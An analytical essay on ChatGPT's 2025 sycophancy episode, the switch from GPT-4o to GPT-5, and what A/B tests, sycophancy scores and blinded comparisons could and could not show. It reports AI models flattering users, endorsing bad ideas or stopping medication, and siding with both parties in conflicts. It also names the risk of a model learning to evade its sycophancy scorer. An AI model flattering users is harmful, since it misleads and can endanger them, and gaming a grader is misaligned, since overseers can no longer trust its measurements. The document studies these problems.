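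Finding the people an update makes worse off can be difficult even for a company that looks for them. In an ordinary A/B test, each user gets only one version, so the company never learns how that person would have reacted to the other. If 70% of the people with the old version are satisfied, and so are 70% of a separate group with the new one, it may be that nobody would feel differently about the two versions, or that the new version disappointed 30% of people and won over a different 30%. *What's the Harm?* (2022) develops methods for calculating limits on the share of people made worse off, which in this example could be anything from 0 to 30%. Side-by-side comparisons help because the same person sees both versions, though usually for only one answer at a time.

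Opinions on flattery seem divided enough for this to matter. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled styles of AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. The other 45.4% preferred a neutral or challenging style. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for advice, some participants called the chatbots "pandering", while others valued the affirmation because they had nobody else to give it.

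OpenAI has confirmed that it relied on aggregate figures in April, but not whether anyone examined how much test users' opinions varied. It is therefore plausible that a large group of them disliked the update, but this is an inference. OpenAI could check it with data it presumably still has.

### Failures too rare for a small test

Some failures are so rare that a small test may contain none. If a severe failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% when *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

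If no severe cases appeared in a test of 20,000 conversations, the true rate could be zero, but it could also be as high as 3 in 20,000, or 0.015%. The test therefore couldn't rule out up to 75,000 severe cases over 500 million conversations. This example doesn't describe HH's actual test or use, and the 500 million that OpenAI reported in April were weekly users, not conversations.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to forecast harmful answers across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as were tested. The method estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if it has not yet produced one, and extrapolates from the prompts with the highest estimates. A developer still has to decide in advance which behaviour to look for.

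The rule of three also assumes that someone would recognise a severe case. A person whom ChatGPT congratulates on giving up medication may click thumbs-up, and the test would then count a failure as a success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that after GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety staff looked for such cases in a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause these symptoms. At the same rate, a test with 20,000 users would include about 14 such people, enough for the company to find some of them if it searched. It would have much more trouble showing that a new version made things worse, because a rise from 14 to 18 could easily be chance.

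Rarity may explain why OpenAI did not anticipate the most alarming conversations, although no published data show how often they occurred with HH. It can't explain why the test missed ordinary flattery. If only one conversation in 50 had contained absurd praise, 20,000 conversations would have included 400 examples, but OpenAI had no measure that counted them.

### Private answers and pooled screenshots

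The usual analysis of an A/B test assumes that one user's version does not affect another user's response. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) lists this among the conditions for a valid estimate of the average effect. The assumption is reasonable while a few people use a new version separately, perhaps without knowing that it is new, but it fails once millions of people have the same version and post its answers on Reddit and X.

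Flattery is especially likely to lose its effect when users compare answers. A user who is told that her idea is genius may be pleased, or at least give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt. When she sees that it also called "shit on a stick" genius, she learns that the compliment was worthless, and she may change her opinion of the model even though it gave her the same answer as before.

Comparing answers can also expose bias in ones that seem fair. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of stories, with each pair describing the same conflict from opposite sides. The model version instructed to be extremely sycophantic told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 63% of pairs, and the version without special instructions did so in 25%. Either person could think their answer was a balanced judgement unless they compared it with the other person's.

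Groups of users have found faults in software this way before. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) examines 15 cases in which people detected or investigated biased or harmful behaviour in algorithms, including photo-cropping tools, through everyday use. According to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), experts often miss problems that users detect quickly, partly because these arise only in situations the experts did not anticipate. The Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied tested ChatGPT for flattery by proposing deliberately bad ideas, posing as someone else, rewording the same question, and giving identical prompts to rival chatbots or other versions of ChatGPT.

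Whether the screenshots of HH changed many minds, or merely gave people who were already annoyed a place to say so, is unknown.

### Whether the loudest users were typical

Perhaps the A/B test was right about what most people wanted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, which leaves open what the others thought. A properly run A/B test assigns versions at random, whereas people choose whether to post complaints, and the funniest screenshots spread the most. Noshin and colleagues reported that Reddit's main ChatGPT forum had 2.3 million weekly visitors. Even if all of them used ChatGPT, they would make up less than 0.5% of its 500 million weekly users in April 2025.

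Vocal users don't all dislike flattery either. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from that forum, written between July and December 2025. They classed 9.96% of the discussion as positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% as negative. These are rough estimates, because software counted emotional words from a list. The posts date from after HH's withdrawal, when many people were mourning GPT-4o, so we can't use them to judge how the forum felt in April. They do suggest that an outcry on Reddit is a poor guide to the balance of opinion, even among Reddit users.

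The test probably measured users' average taste in the moment roughly correctly, but that would not make the release a good decision. The participants in the Science study sincerely preferred replies that left them less willing to repair their relationships, so a majority can like a model that serves them badly. The critics could also be right about HH without being typical users. If it praised a terrible business plan, the praise was unearned no matter how many users minded.

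OpenAI could learn much more from its records of 24–28 April. If HH kept its lead in ratings through the weekend among people who posted nothing, the critics were probably unrepresentative. If each user's ratings fell as they had more conversations, users were tiring of the flattery. A sudden drop on the same day among both heavy and light users would suggest that the screenshots had changed their opinions. If a sizeable group gave HH bad ratings from the start, the average probably hid their dislike. OpenAI has not disclosed whether ratings or return visits declined that weekend.

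A new experiment could better separate these explanations. OpenAI could have HH and its predecessor answer past prompts from a random sample of users, then show those users the unlabelled answers and ask which they preferred and how strongly. Half the users would see the public screenshots first. If that half disliked HH much more than the other half did, the pooled evidence had changed people's minds. If both halves preferred HH, the A/B test had measured their taste correctly. Later blinded ratings of GPT-4o and GPT-5 can't replace this experiment, because they compare a different pair of models. Someone other than the users would also have to judge whether the advice was good, because users' preferences alone don't show that.

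## The August 2025 replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5

In April, OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT more flattering, and its release process had no test that measured flattery. By August it had such a test and had used sycophancy scores in training GPT-5. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the launch post of 7 August, advertised the new model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and promised fewer unnecessary emojis. OpenAI had therefore detected at least part of this personality shift before release, and wanted it. Users noticed the difference within hours, and many of them hated it. OpenAI had misjudged how people would react to losing both GPT-4o's manner and the model itself.

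### How OpenAI scored sycophancy

OpenAI describes the method only briefly in the system card. It had the model respond to conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, scored each answer for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal in training. According to the launch post, OpenAI also added examples that would normally lead a model to agree too readily, and trained GPT-5 not to do so.

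The invented replies about the flawed business plan show how such a signal can change which reply scores higher. With accuracy and users' clicks weighted equally, the flattering reply scored 0.70 and the candid one 0.60. Suppose the flattering reply now gets a sycophancy score of 0.9 and the candid one 0.1, and training subtracts a fifth of that score from each total. The flattering reply falls to 0.52 and the candid one to 0.58, so the candid reply scores higher even though users still prefer to click on the flattering one.

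OpenAI reported sycophancy results for two of the models that make up GPT-5: gpt-5-main, the fast model that answers most questions and directly succeeds GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, a slower model that reasons at length before it answers. On a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could provoke a bad reply, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. (One sentence in the system card swaps the first two numbers, but the accompanying table has them right.) In the launch post, OpenAI described the same improvement as a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%, so the score appears to be the share of replies that were sycophantic. Because the messages were chosen to provoke flattery, 14.5% doesn't measure how often GPT-4o flattered people in everyday use.

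To measure sycophancy in everyday use, OpenAI took a random sample of answers from early A/B tests of gpt-5-main. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so it is unclear how often users encountered sycophancy with either model. The drop in real conversations was at least as large as the 64% drop on the fixed test, which suggests that GPT-5's improvement was not limited to provocative prompts.

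The sycophancy results should be read with caution because OpenAI used sycophancy scores both to train the model and to evaluate it. A model trained this way can learn to avoid whatever the scorer penalises. For instance, it might stop calling a bad business plan brilliant but still approve of it in a calmer tone. OpenAI did not say who or what assigned the scores, or whether it used the same scorer for training and testing. Elsewhere in the system card, it used language models to grade answers.

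The comparison also used the latest GPT-4o, probably the late March version that OpenAI had restored after the April rollback. Unfortunately, OpenAI has never published a score for HH, the update it withdrew, which would show how strongly this test would have flagged the problem in April.

### What the score left out

The fall in the sycophancy score from 0.145 to 0.052 doesn't show whether the model became warmer or colder, or chattier or terser. If a user says that her father is home from hospital, one model might reply, "Good news. Check his medication schedule." Another might spend a paragraph saying how relieved she must be and asking how he is coping. Both replies should get the same sycophancy score, because neither flatters her or endorses anything false, but she may feel very differently about them.

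Training against flattery may have made GPT-5 colder. Encouragement and flattery often use the same words, so a model penalized for flattery can drop both. OpenAI has not published a test of this. A low sycophancy score doesn't require a cold manner, though. GPT-5 came with four optional personalities (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd), and OpenAI said they all met or exceeded its internal standard for sycophancy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described Listener as "warm and laid-back" and the default as "clear, neutral, and adaptable". Few users who missed GPT-4o's warmth on launch day would have known to look for Listener in the settings.

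Attachment is even harder to measure, because it depends on a person's history with the model. Someone who has talked to GPT-4o every night for a year may value a reply that a grader would find unremarkable. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that emotional dependency and distress were "particularly challenging to measure", partly because they seemed to be rare, though important. It was asking clinicians and human-computer interaction researchers for feedback on its definitions and tests. That work concerned harmful dependency, but many people can be fond of a chatbot without being harmed by it.

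OpenAI foresaw some displeasure, acknowledging in the launch post that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction, but it said it had also achieved "other measurable gains". It did not report how satisfied people in the A/B tests were. Those tests could hardly have measured the effect of removing the older models anyway, because ChatGPT still offered them until the launch.

### The launch and the router

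GPT-5 began to reach users on Thursday 7 August. As each account received it, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and several other models disappeared from the menu. Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that when users reopened old conversations, the nearest GPT-5 equivalent answered instead of the original model. Developers who paid for direct access kept the old models, which were covered by a published retirement policy.

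Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the removal "definitely wasn't a cost thing". He told Heath (2025), in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, that OpenAI wanted to simplify the product because ordinary users found it overwhelming to choose a model for each question. The complaint was reasonable, since a newcomer couldn't tell from the names whether o3 was better or worse than GPT-4o.

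OpenAI's solution was a router, a program that selects a model for each message. The choice depends on the type of conversation, how hard the question seems, whether the answer requires tools such as web search, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on signals that include users' ratings and when they switch models manually. Once users reach their usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model handles their messages.

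The router broke on launch day. Altman wrote the next day that it had been out of commission "for a chunk of the day", so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess* (Edwards, 2025), an Ars Technica article, reports that the failure made ChatGPT keep choosing its weaker models unless people added phrases like "think harder".

The system was still unpredictable after the fault was repaired. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, warned that someone asking "GPT-5" a question sometimes got one of the best models available and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within a single conversation. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025), Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said he believed the router might send parts of the same question to different models and combine the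 answers, though he could not confirm it. OpenAI describes the router only as choosing a model, so his theory remains a guess. Even without combined answers, switching between models could make the chatbot seem moody if they differed in tone as well as ability.

### The complaints and the reversals

A Reddit thread called "GPT-5 is horrible" quickly passed 4,000 comments. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes users who had lost a working method from those who had lost something personal. One paying user, who had used separate models for logic, writing and research, asked what kind of company "deletes a workflow of 8 models overnight". Another, who had been confiding in GPT-4.5 and called it their only friend, said they got a single sentence of "cut-and-dry corporate bs" the morning after the change.

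OpenAI gave way in stages:

- **8 August:** During a question session on Reddit, Altman asked whether GPT-4o alone would satisfy people or whether they needed GPT-4.1 too. Around noon in California he promised to restore GPT-4o for subscribers to the Plus plan and to watch how much they used it. He also promised Plus users double the GPT-5 limits and clearer information about which model had answered. Once the rollout was stable, he added, OpenAI would make GPT-5 warmer.
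- **9 August:** OpenAI added GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro to the main menu and let users check which model had written a reply.
- **10 August:** Altman announced that paying users would get 3,000 GPT-5 Thinking messages a week. Plus users had started with 200.
- **12 August:** GPT-4o returned to the menu for all paying users, who could also switch on several other old models in the settings. For GPT-5, users could now choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking. Altman said that most users should find the coming warmer personality less annoying than GPT-4o's.
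- **13 August:** Heath reported Turley's commitment to give notice before any future retirement of GPT-4o.
- **15 August:** OpenAI released the warmer GPT-5.

Accounts conflict on whether subscribers to the $200 Pro plan could still use the old models in the meantime. Turley said in an interview that OpenAI had kept all of them available to Pro users. But Edwards reported on 11 August that even Pro users could choose only from the GPT-5 family. The old models may have been available through a setting that few people found, which would fit OpenAI's emphasis on 12 August that GPT-4o was back "by default". Free users did not get GPT-4o back.

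OpenAI said it made the 15 August change in response to complaints that GPT-5 was "too reserved and professional". To make the model warmer, it added small acknowledgements such as "Good question" or "Great start", and an occasional word about the user's circumstances. The company distinguished this warmth from sycophancy, which it defined as excessive flattery that can feel insincere. It reported no rise in sycophancy on the internal tests it had used before the launch, but published no new scores.

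Others use the term "sycophancy" more broadly than OpenAI does. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), a commentary published before the update, gives the phrase "Great question!" as an example of "abject sycophancy". A test built on OpenAI's definition could therefore correctly show no increase while some users felt that the flattery was gradually returning. Altman seems to have accepted that no single default would resolve the disagreement. In a post quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025), he said "the real solution" was to let people customise ChatGPT's style much more.

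### What surprised the company

On 8 August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, even if GPT-5 was better in most ways. Turley told Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that he was surprised by "the level of attachment people have about a model".

Altman also wrote that OpenAI had been closely tracking people's attachment to models for about a year, and shortly before the launch the company publicly acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency. But Turley said OpenAI had worried about people relying too much on AI in general and had not expected such strong feelings about one particular model. At a dinner with journalists on 14 August, Altman said the company had assumed just about everyone would be happy with an upgrade, according to Platformer's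 *My dinner with Altman*.

Turley also said he had thought that GPT-5 addressed much of the criticism of GPT-4o, "even vibes-wise", which may explain more. That criticism came from people who disliked GPT-4o's manner and had complained about its flattery for months after April. People who were content with the model had little reason to post about it until it disappeared. If OpenAI judged what users wanted mainly from complaints, it could satisfy nearly all the critics and still be surprised by everyone else's reaction.

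The discontent did not show up in usage figures either. Turley said that ChatGPT's use had grown since the launch, but warned that such data "might not actually show" how the most committed users felt. Altman put the share of people in unhealthy relationships with the chatbot at "way under" 1%, as quoted in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025). He may well be right, though he gave no method for the estimate. With 700 million weekly users, 1% would be 7 million people, so even a much smaller share could post a large number of grieving messages on Reddit while total usage rose.

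Turley was also uneasy about part of what people wanted back. When users called ChatGPT their best or only friend, he said, it did not feel like something he had meant to build. Casey Fiesler, a professor quoted by Willison, said OpenAI had good reason to make the chatbot more careful with people who relied on it for life advice, but that those same people could experience a sudden change as a painful loss. Her concern was the timing as much as the new personality, and advance notice would have helped with the timing.

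### Five changes at once

Users who opened ChatGPT after the switch met several changes together.

| What changed | What a user might notice | When OpenAI eased it |
|---|---|---|
| A new default model | Shorter, cooler or less playful answers | 15 August, with a warmer default |
| Automatic routing | Answers that varied in quality or tone | From 8 August, with repairs and later manual choices |
| Loss of choice | No way back to a familiar model | 12 August, for paying users |
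| New usage limits | Blocked requests or a weaker substitute model | 8–12 August, with higher limits |
| Broken workflows | Old prompts that no longer gave useful results | 12 August, in part, as some old models returned |

Workflows broke because people had spent months adjusting their prompts to one model, and the same prompts produced different results in another. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the hype around the name GPT-5 near the top of his list of reasons for the confused reception. He added that it was often unclear whether people were reacting to the basic model, the router or the Thinking version.

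A user who asked for advice on 7 August and got one curt sentence might naturally post that "GPT-5 has no personality", and her complaint could have any of four explanations. OpenAI's training may have made gpt-5-main less effusive. The broken router may have passed over a better model. She may have reached a limit and been talking to the mini version. Or her favourite may have been GPT-4.5, as it was for the person who lost their only friend, in which case she was comparing two models that OpenAI's published sycophancy scores did not compare. In all four cases, she would be right that ChatGPT had changed.

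Sorting the posts by topic would not isolate reactions to the personality change, because a single post can cover several changes. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are still fuming about GPT-5's downgrades*, one of the most popular complaints combines short replies, "less 'personality'", tight limits and the lack of other models. Another user objected to being part of "a forced A/B test with no way out". The rollout was less informative than a real A/B test because it had no comparison group.

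The wording of some protests is also doubtful evidence. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, reported receiving many private messages that begged for GPT-4o's return and had clearly been written by GPT-4o. The senders may have been sincere, but GPT-4o's description of its own appeal doesn't reveal much about what they had noticed.

The broken router probably doesn't explain all of the anger. Altman said on 8 August that GPT-5 would seem smarter from that day, but Goldman described a groundswell of complaints over the following weekend. Most people still couldn't choose GPT-4o then, so the continuing anger might have been about the lack of that option in the model menu.

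Two facts are better evidence that GPT-5's new manner was part of the problem. OpenAI had deliberately made the model less effusive, and users who called it "abrupt and sharp" were describing a change in the same direction. Many also asked for GPT-4o by name, while people who cared only about choice would probably have wanted all the earlier models back. The requests for GPT-4o are weaker evidence than they seem, because it had been most people's default for a year and they may have wanted whatever they were used to.

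It seems likely that many users detected a real personality shift. The protest isn't evidence of how many would have minded it if GPT-4o had stayed in the menu, or how many could have told the models apart without their names. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) confirms that the rollout was incomplete on 8 August, so accounts with GPT-5 could have been compared with those still waiting for it. But each account lost its old models when it gained the new one, so the comparison would have measured the effect of both changes together. Isolating the effect of the model's manner required putting the same question to both models and hiding which had written which answer, as later blinded tests did.

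## Blinded comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5

Several groups ran blinded comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5 after the August protest, and the results were much closer than the protest suggested. People slightly preferred GPT-4o when they saw the models' natural answers, while GPT-5 did better when the organisers limited the answers' length. All of these groups asked people which answer they preferred, not whether they could tell which model was which.

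### Surge AI's study

The most detailed comparison came from Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers. Surge funded the study and ran it without any developer's involvement. Its business benefits from a finding that human raters notice what benchmarks miss, but it had no obvious reason to favor either model.

Surge hired 490 vetted evaluators, who spent 750 hours on 850 conversations, about 53 minutes each. Evaluators wrote prompts on subjects where personality matters, such as a sensitive decision or something they wanted to vent about. Surge left out science, technology and advanced reasoning. Both models replied under the labels "Model A" and "Model B", which Surge assigned at random for each conversation.

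Evaluators then gave each model's answer 13 ratings. They judged its overall quality and tone, noted whether the model had refused the request, and checked for ten kinds of problem: length, depth, follow-up questions, conversational style, engagement, emotional intelligence, sycophancy, truthfulness, relevance and failure to follow instructions. They explained their ratings in writing and chose the better answer.

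Blinded evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with the other 9% tied. They marked GPT-4o as having some problem with sycophancy 9% of the time and GPT-5 2% of the time. OpenAI's internal scores also showed a drop. More than half of each model's answers sounded robotic to the evaluators. GPT-5's did so more often, which supports the users who called it robotic in August, but those users wanted GPT-4o back, and most of its answers sounded robotic too. Both models tended to produce bulleted lists when people wanted a friend to listen.

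GPT-4o's answers often lacked a follow-up question, so some evaluators felt it was being dismissive or trying to get rid of them, despite its reputation as the warmer model. GPT-5 more often invited them to continue, but its invitations were formulaic, typically an offer to draft a note or suggest an outline.

Evaluators could count the same trait for or against a model. One evaluator, frustrated by a lack of success in dating, got mostly reassurance from GPT-4o and preferred GPT-5 because it also suggested what to change. Another felt that GPT-4o had sensed their vulnerability as a friend would, while GPT-5 had satisfied only their "need for logic".

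### How solid the five-point lead is

Surge's figures support its statement that evaluators "slightly preferred" GPT-4o, but not its other statement that they showed a "clear preference" for it.

To check, give each conversation a score of +1 if the evaluator preferred GPT-4o, −1 if they preferred GPT-5 and 0 for a tie. The average is 0.48 − 0.43 = 0.05, a lead of 5 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the lead would typically vary by chance between studies of this size, is:

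√[(0.48 + 0.43 − 0.05²) / 850] = √(0.9075 / 850) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points

The 95% confidence interval for the 5-point lead is about −1.4 to 11.4 points, or 1.96 standard errors on either side. It includes zero, so Surge's result is compatible with no preference. If evaluators had no preference on average, about one study in eight would still find a gap this large in either direction. Surge rounded its percentages, so the lead could have been as large as 6 points, but the interval would still barely include zero.

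The calculation is right only if the 850 votes are independent, but they came from 490 people. Someone who likes warm answers will probably choose the warmer one each time, so her second vote adds less information than a new person's first. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of conversations per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's votes are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' votes) to 1 (always the same).

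Surge did not report how many conversations each evaluator did. If everyone did about the same number, *m* is 850/490, or 1.73. With a *ρ* of 0.3, chosen for illustration, the standard error rises to 3.6 points and the interval widens to between −2.1 and 12.1. An uneven workload would widen the interval further. If 400 evaluators did one conversation each and the other 90 did five, *m* should be the average weighted by conversation, which is 3.1. With the same *ρ*, the interval then runs from −3.2 to 13.2.

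None of this shows that the evaluators were indifferent. GPT-4o's true lead could be 10 points, and a larger study might have confirmed it.

It is also somewhat unclear what counted as a tie. In its main text, Surge describes a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Its appendix instead lists eight options with no neutral one, and the middle two are for people who were unsure or saw a negligible difference. The 9% presumably combines those two. The 48–43 split is for overall preference, although the appendix also includes a separate question about which answer was better on personality alone. An evaluator could therefore have preferred GPT-4o's manner but voted for GPT-5 because of its advice.

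It isn't clear which version of GPT-5 the evaluators saw. Surge accessed both models through OpenAI's API, under names ending in "latest", which can point to different versions over time. Its write-up is undated. If Surge ran the study after 15 August, and OpenAI had updated the API version along with ChatGPT, the evaluators rated the warmer GPT-5 rather than the one people had protested about.

### The public voting site

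In August 2025 an anonymous developer known as @flowersslop opened a website for comparing GPT-4o and GPT-5. Visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds. In each round they saw two unlabelled answers to the same prompt, on subjects from creative writing to technical problems, and picked one. The site then showed which model they had preferred. According to VentureBeat, the tool drew more than 213,000 views in about a week, and a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5.

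That majority is weak evidence because only people who had heard of the site could vote, and VentureBeat relied on the results that some of them chose to share. People who were surprised by their result, or pleased that it contradicted the protesters, had more reason to post it. Individual results were also noisy. Over five rounds, someone who picks at random always ends up "favouring" one model, and has a 37.5% chance of favouring it by at least four votes to one.

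The developer gave both models the same system message, which told them to give short answers without formatting, "because else its too easy to see which one is which". This was a sensible precaution, since a voter who recognised GPT-4o by its emojis could vote for the model they already favoured.

But emojis, length and layout are part of a model's personality. Suppose a user writes that she has failed her driving test again. One model sends three paragraphs of sympathy with a heart at the end, and the other sends two sentences and a list of things to practise. If both must reply in two plain sentences, their answers may be nearly identical, and a voter who would have cared a great deal about the original difference would have little basis for choosing between them.

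According to VentureBeat, the restriction isolated the models' basic use of language, which it called the core experience of most users. But most users saw ChatGPT answers with formatting and no such limit on length, and some of the August complaints were specifically about short replies. The blinded comparison therefore tested whether people preferred one model's wording without much of the rest of its style.

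Another approach is to leave the answers alone and adjust the votes afterwards. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the public voting site Chatbot Arena, introduced such an adjustment for length, headers, bold text and lists. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar method for Showdown, a ranking based on votes in the company's own chat application. Scale AI estimates each model's strength, *β*, along with the effect of each difference in style. For models 1 and 2, the chance that a user prefers the first is:

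*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*₁ − *β*₂ + *γ* · *φ*))

where *φ* stands for the differences between the two answers in length, formatting and loading time, and *γ* for how much users care about each. Length mattered a lot. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival (a token is a word or part of one) won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

Scale AI removes the effects of response length and layout because it wants to rank models by capability. Length and layout are also relevant to personality, so the scores with and without the adjustment are both useful here. If a model's lead disappears after the adjustment, that would suggest people liked it for the length or layout of its responses, which may be a good reason to prefer it.

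### Other votes and a test with stories

Showdown did not include GPT-4o, so it can't show whether users preferred GPT-4o or GPT-5. It does show that GPT-5's ranking depends heavily on which model the name refers to. In September 2025, gpt-5-chat, the version without extended reasoning that both Surge and @flowersslop used, ranked first. Scale AI later added the reasoning model, gpt-5, which users ranked far lower, and its rank fell as its reasoning effort increased. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* lists gpt-5-chat as joint first among 22 entries after adjusting for style, and the reasoning model as 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and joint 21st at high.

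Scale AI suspected that interrupting people mid-conversation had something to do with this, so it asked annotators to write prompts specifically to test gpt-5 against 12 other models. gpt-5 lost to 11 of them. Scale AI notes that OpenAI had optimised gpt-5 for developers' tasks such as coding. Still, ChatGPT's router sent some messages to a reasoning model, so a blinded test of gpt-5-chat alone may overstate the quality of what users received in August.

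Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, included GPT-4o in its blinded votes. It listed the late March 2025 version, which appears to be the one OpenAI restored after the April rollback. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* ranked GPT-4o joint second for text and gpt-5-chat tenth. By 22 November 2026, newer models had overtaken both, but GPT-4o still ranked higher, at 101st of 427 compared with 126th for gpt-5-chat (Arena, 2026). GPT-4o also ranked higher on software prompts, at 128th compared with 147th, so its advantage was not confined to emotional conversations.

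The difference was small, however. For questions about images, GPT-4o scored 1234 on Arena in October 2025 and gpt-5-chat scored 1212. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 22-point gap means GPT-4o should win about 53% of decided votes between them. Surge's evaluators also chose GPT-4o 53% of the time, excluding ties. The agreement is partly luck, given how different the tasks were, and Arena infers its scores from votes against many opponents. But those two scores are based on tens of thousands of votes, which makes it more likely that a slight preference for GPT-4o was real.

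An Arena score also applies only to the exact version that people voted on. Willison recorded that in April 2025 the site's operators complained that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was a customised version optimised for human preference.

GPT-5 did better in a test with fiction. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read unlabelled pairs of short stories, 40 of which compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5's stories won 60.0% of the readers' votes with its reasoning effort set automatically (95% interval 52.6–69.5%) and 62.9% with high effort (55.9–72.7%). Both intervals exclude an even split. An automated judge picked GPT-5's story in all 40 pairs, so it was a poor substitute for the readers, who often disagreed with one another. Across those pairs and 20 more from two DeepSeek models, one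 reader chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 36.7%.

GPT-5 thus came out ahead in the two tests that restricted length, @flowersslop's and this one, where every story had 400–600 words, while GPT-4o did better in the tests without a limit. Some of GPT-4o's appeal may have come from the length and layout of its answers. These four tests can't establish that, because they also differed in their tasks, their voters and the version of GPT-5. Rerunning Surge's prompts with half the answers cut to equal length would be a fairer check.

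### Why preference is a poor guide to detection

If 100 people could always recognise GPT-4o, and half loved it while half hated it, their blinded votes would split 50–50, just as they would if the two models were identical. Surge's near-draw is therefore not evidence that the people who complained in August had imagined the change.

A lopsided vote would be more informative than a close one, because people can't consistently prefer one of two things that seem the same to them. But they might consistently prefer GPT-5's stories, for example, without knowing that GPT-5 wrote them.

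Research on AI and human writing shows how loosely the two abilities are connected. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) reports that people did well above chance at telling chatbots' answers from therapists'. Whether someone could do so did not significantly predict how they rated the answers. Accuracy also varies a great deal with the material and the judge:

- Experts correctly identified human and AI text 87.6% of the time over about 9,000 examples in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), which measured preference separately.
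- In a game with 1.5 million players, Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023), in *Human or Not?*, found that people who chatted with a bot for two minutes recognised it as one 60% of the time.
- For *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 students and graduates each judged six poems. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the machine's as human, which works out at 51% correct overall.

Two OpenAI models probably resemble each other more than a chatbot resembles a therapist, but their regular users have had months of practice. So 60% is a reasonable guess at how well those users might do, and a useful effect size to plan for.

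Software can tell some models apart. In *Forty Questions* (2026), a program identified all ten models hidden behind random code names, using their one-word answers to about 95 questions. Users don't compare models that way, and what they can notice in an ordinary answer remains to be tested.

### A blinded identification test

The missing experiment would recruit people who had used GPT-4o regularly before August 2025 and show them two answers to the same prompt, one from GPT-4o and one from gpt-5-chat. Participants would guess which answer came from GPT-4o, then say which they preferred and what they had based their guess on. The researchers would record these three responses separately.

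In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), participants read a Reddit user's earlier posts, then decided which of two replies that person had written. They could reread the posts at any time. A similar test of GPT-4o could give half the participants a set of its old answers to consult and have the others rely on memory. Only the second group would be in the same position as users who felt in August 2025 that ChatGPT had changed. That group will become harder to recruit as people forget GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026.

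People who guess will be right half the time. To distinguish a true accuracy of 60% from guessing, the researchers need enough trials that chance alone would rarely produce such a score (the usual limit is 5%, counting both directions) and that they would detect the real ability 80% of the time. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, so the number of trials is:

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

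About 111 correct answers out of 194 would then be enough to reject guessing, or one or two more by an exact calculation. The number of trials needed depends heavily on how often people answer correctly. If they were right 70% of the time, 47 trials would be enough, but at 55% it would take 783.

The 194 trials must be independent, and the simplest way to ensure this is to have 194 people do one each. If each person does ten and *ρ* is 0.1, the correction used for Surge's evaluators raises the total to about 369 trials, which requires 37 people. The analysis should also give each participant and each prompt its own baseline, as *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* did for its readers and story pairs.

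Repeating trials does show how much people differ in ability, though. An average of 60% could mean that everyone can faintly sense the difference, or that a fifth of people always know and the rest are guessing. With 20 trials per person, these cases are easy to separate, because a guesser has only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If a few people turned out to be very good at telling the models apart, a company could reasonably take their complaints more seriously than a typical user's.

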